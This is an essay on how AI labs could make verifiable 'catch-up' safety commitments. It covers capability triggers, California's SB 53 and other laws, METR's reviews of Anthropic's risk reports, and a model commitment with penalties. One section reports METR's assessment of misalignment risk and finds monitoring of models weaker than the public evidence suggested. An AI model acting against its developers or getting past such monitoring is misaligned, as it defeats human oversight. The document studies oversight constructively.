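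People can check whether a commitment persists by tracking a company's published rules over time, and they already do. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, criticized Anthropic in October for dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply from Amodei, who defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed costly safety measures the company had taken over the same year, including strong safeguards against biological weapons. Both the criticism and the reply can be accurate, because a company can spend heavily on safety while dropping the particular promise someone was relying on. A commitment therefore needs to say which parts the company may not change.

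### When a lab has caught up

A commitment that begins when a lab catches up needs a way to tell when that has happened, and the result depends on which benchmarks are used. On the ones SpaceXAI chose for Grok 4.7, the company would be ahead of OpenAI but still behind Anthropic if being ahead means winning most of the tests. A lab that wanted to delay its commitment could choose benchmarks on which it still trails.

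The lab could also insist on being first before it invests in safety. According to Calvin, Anthropic said in September that "you can't do safety from second place", a remark Amodei later agreed the company could have handled better. Anyone who holds that view can always find a reason to delay the investment.

Unreleased models make it even harder to check whether a lab has caught up. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an internal system called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than the company's Mythos 5, though worse in some areas. Competitors could not have known how far ahead Anthropic was. A follower could use this uncertainty to claim that the leaders must have better models they haven't released. It could also withhold its own best model and appear further behind than it is.

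One possible trigger is an index run by someone else. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale by estimating a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. The expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model exactly as capable as the benchmark is difficult should get half the marks. Two models can then go on the same scale even if they took different tests, provided enough other models took both. This makes it harder for a lab to choose flattering benchmarks. But the index still depends on which benchmarks go into it, a lab can train for those, and Epoch can't score a model it has never seen.

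METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If the longest horizon doubles every d months, the gap between a leader with horizon L and a follower with horizon F is

d × log₂(L / F) months.

Suppose d is 4, the leader can do 16-hour tasks, and the follower can do 8-hour tasks. The follower is then four months behind. But if the follower's true horizon could be anywhere from 4 to 16 hours, the gap could be anywhere from eight months to zero, so a promise that takes effect at "three months behind" has no clear starting date. The tasks also mostly involve software, so a lab could catch up on them while still trailing in biology.

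Tests can also become too easy to measure a model's full abilities. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR would have needed more hard tasks to do so from testing alone. A promise that takes effect when a model reaches a stated horizon would be difficult to apply to such a model.

Fixed dates avoid all this. When xAI promised a finished safety framework within three months and missed the deadline, everybody could see it. But a date may have little to do with the danger. If a lab caught up a year early, it would go a year without the safety work it promised. If it never caught up, it would pay for protections its models may not need, though that wouldn't harm anyone else. I would still trust a date more than any single measure of capability. The best arrangement is probably for the commitment to take effect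 when the lab reaches parity, or on a fixed date at the latest.

### What the law lets others verify

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must "write, implement, comply with," and publish a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

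Under SB 53, a lab that wrote a catch-up commitment into its framework would have a legal duty to follow it, though the law doesn't set a minimum for staff or computing power or require an independent audit. The lab could get out of the commitment by amending the framework, which the law allows if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. It could also, apparently, make its ambitious promises in one document and its enforceable ones in another. Calvin complains that Anthropic created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with no binding rules on internal deployments. Amodei defended this too, as needed for flexibility.

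*Trust but Verify* (2026), a paper by Singer, Bateman and colleagues from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes the idea behind SB 53. Companies know most about the technology, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. Singer and colleagues call the law a "critical first step", but they want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. They leave other important choices to the people implementing the law, such as how detailed a framework has to be. That choice matters a great deal for a catch-up commitment, because a vague framework could say "We will devote appropriate resources to safety", and nobody could show that the company had broken that promise.

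Employees may notice a broken promise first. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. A lab that has put off safety has few such employees, so this protection covers few of its staff. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, though it is less help to an engineer who sees something dangerous but legal.

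New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee those developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois too.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Signatories must define measurable risk levels in advance, including at least one that the model hasn't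 reached. They also promise to give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money and computing power. This promise is closer to a rule on inputs than anything in the American laws, but the code doesn't say how much is enough. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

US federal policy relies on goodwill. Fortune (2026) describes President Trump's June order on reviewing frontier models as a voluntary collaboration with the companies. In September, the heads or presidents of six companies, including Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding.

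The accord contains part of what a catch-up commitment needs. An outside auditor could count processors, and an independent board committee could back a safety officer. But the accord doesn't set a minimum for resources or give anyone the power to stop a release. Gan notes that it also has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so a lab could fail its audit without the public finding out. But Meta and xAI can't use the accord to justify waiting, because it doesn't mention parity.

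### What METR could establish at Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk several times in 2026, on different terms, and the reviews give some idea of how much an outside checker can find out. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's February claim of very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR had access to some unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim.

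Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined a different question for METR in October, which was whether models available by July might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

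Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

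That last finding is the most useful one here because someone who read only what Anthropic published would have thought too highly of its monitoring, and one confidential document was enough to correct that impression. However, reviewers of a company's own report can find gaps in the argument but can't tell whether the company left out something important.

METR got much more information in its next assessment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that from August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training and interviews with researchers. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Anthropic had said publicly that AI made its research less than twice as fast, while its private central estimate was just below 2 and it thought a higher figure plausible.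 METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is a warning for anyone writing a trigger, because a company's own estimate that it is just short of a threshold is hard to trust, even if honest, when crossing it would be inconvenient. Anthropic had also updated two of its thresholds since its previous risk report.

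According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions, but the public saw little of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern, particularly for anyone who wants the race to slow down. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what they are taking on trust. Even with the full evidence, METR was quite uncertain, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

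Checking a catch-up commitment is easier than what METR was attempting, because the number of people on a safety team is mostly a matter of record, while how much AI speeds up research is a matter of judgment. Apart from disputes about what counts as safety work, a reviewer with the same access could probably determine within weeks whether a lab had met a minimum for staff and computing power. The reviewer could publish the answer without helping the lab's rivals much. METR (2026) also argues that, for the risk of misalignment, assessing a whole company at intervals is much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. Regular company-wide assessments would also suit a catch-up commitment, because a budget belongs to the company rather than to one model, and a lab may use its best model internally for months before selling it.

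Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. Some of METR's staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR discloses, and METR works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away its authority at any time. METR disagreed with Anthropic on important points in its reviews, so the charge that it can't be a meaningful check seems too strong. But Gyges is right about authority. Nuclear operators also sent their own people to inspect each other, and that worked partly because a regulator and an insurer could act on what they found.

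### A model commitment

The following draft tries to deal with these problems. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how much safety work is enough.

1. **Trigger.** The commitment takes effect on the earliest of three dates: when an outside index named in advance gives the company's best model, released or internal, a score that a rival's released model first reached no more than four months before; when one of its executives publicly claims parity; or on December 31, 2027.
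2. **Minimum resources.** In every quarter, safety research and testing get at least 15 percent of the computing power that the company uses for research and development. At least a tenth of its technical staff work on safety.
3. **Stop authority.** A named safety officer can halt any release or internal deployment. Only the board can overrule or dismiss the officer, and it must give its reasons in writing to the verifier.
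4. **Deadline.** The officer has this authority from the first day. The company provides the computing power within three months and the staff within a year, and keeps both in place for at least five years.
5. **Verifier.** An outside body has access to computing records, staff lists, internal models, safety warnings and incident reports. It publishes a finding on each clause every six months. The company can redact trade secrets but not the findings, and it can't replace the verifier on its own.
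6. **Penalty.** The company deposits $2 billion with a third party when it signs. If a breach lasts more than 60 days after the verifier reports it, the money goes to independent safety research, and the company releases no new frontier model until it has fixed the problem.

The deposit is sized to make a breach cost more than it saves. Suppose the company spends $10 billion a year on computing power for research and development, so the minimum costs it $1.5 billion. If the verifier has an 80 percent chance of catching a breach, a company that skips a year can expect to lose 0.8 × its $2 billion deposit, or $1.6 billion, slightly more than it saves. If the chance is only 50 percent, the expected loss is $1 billion, less than it saves. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be less than a thousandth of the saving. A lab in a close race may also gain much more from cheating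 than the cost of the computing power, so the ban on new releases is probably the more important half of the penalty.

| Evasion | Does the draft prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Keep the best model internal to look further behind | Mostly, since internal models count and the final date applies anyway |
| Claim that rivals have something better in private | Yes, because only their released models count |
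| Deliver most of the resources in the last year | Yes, because the minimum for computing power applies every quarter |
| Relabel product work as safety | Partly, since the verifier can sample jobs but some cases are unclear |
| Fill the safety team with beginners | No |
| Appoint an officer who never objects | No |
| Choose easy tests or search carelessly for incidents | Partly, since the verifier can run its own tests and searches |
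| Rewrite or abandon the commitment | Partly, since the company loses its deposit |

Both failures concern the quality of the people involved. A commitment could require that a third of the safety staff have five years' experience, but a lab could meet that by hiring experienced people who don't raise objections. The verifier can partly address the problem with the officer by publishing how many written warnings staff sent and how many changed a decision. Readers could then see if, for example, staff sent 40 warnings and none changed a decision.

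The more serious gap is that a lab could abandon the commitment. A lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars could decide that getting out of it was worth paying $2 billion, and no private verifier could stop its next release. A court order could, which is why the auditor in Meta's child safety settlement is in a stronger position than METR. But courts usually get involved only after somebody has been hurt. Without a court order, the lab could make the promise in a contract with a large customer or an insurer, who could sue to enforce it and would have to agree to any change.

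Rivals could make the commitment easier to keep by signing the same one. The draft could borrow from Meta's settlement and raise the minimum automatically once enough competitors accept it. Companies would need legal advice before agreeing on this, since Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

The lab should sign the commitment and pay the deposit while it is still behind. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the temptation to cut corners grows as the gap closes, so a lab that waits until it has caught up to negotiate the details will do so when it has the most to gain from weak terms. Two billion dollars is a lot for a company that is still catching up, but a smaller deposit that grew with its research budget would be easier to raise.
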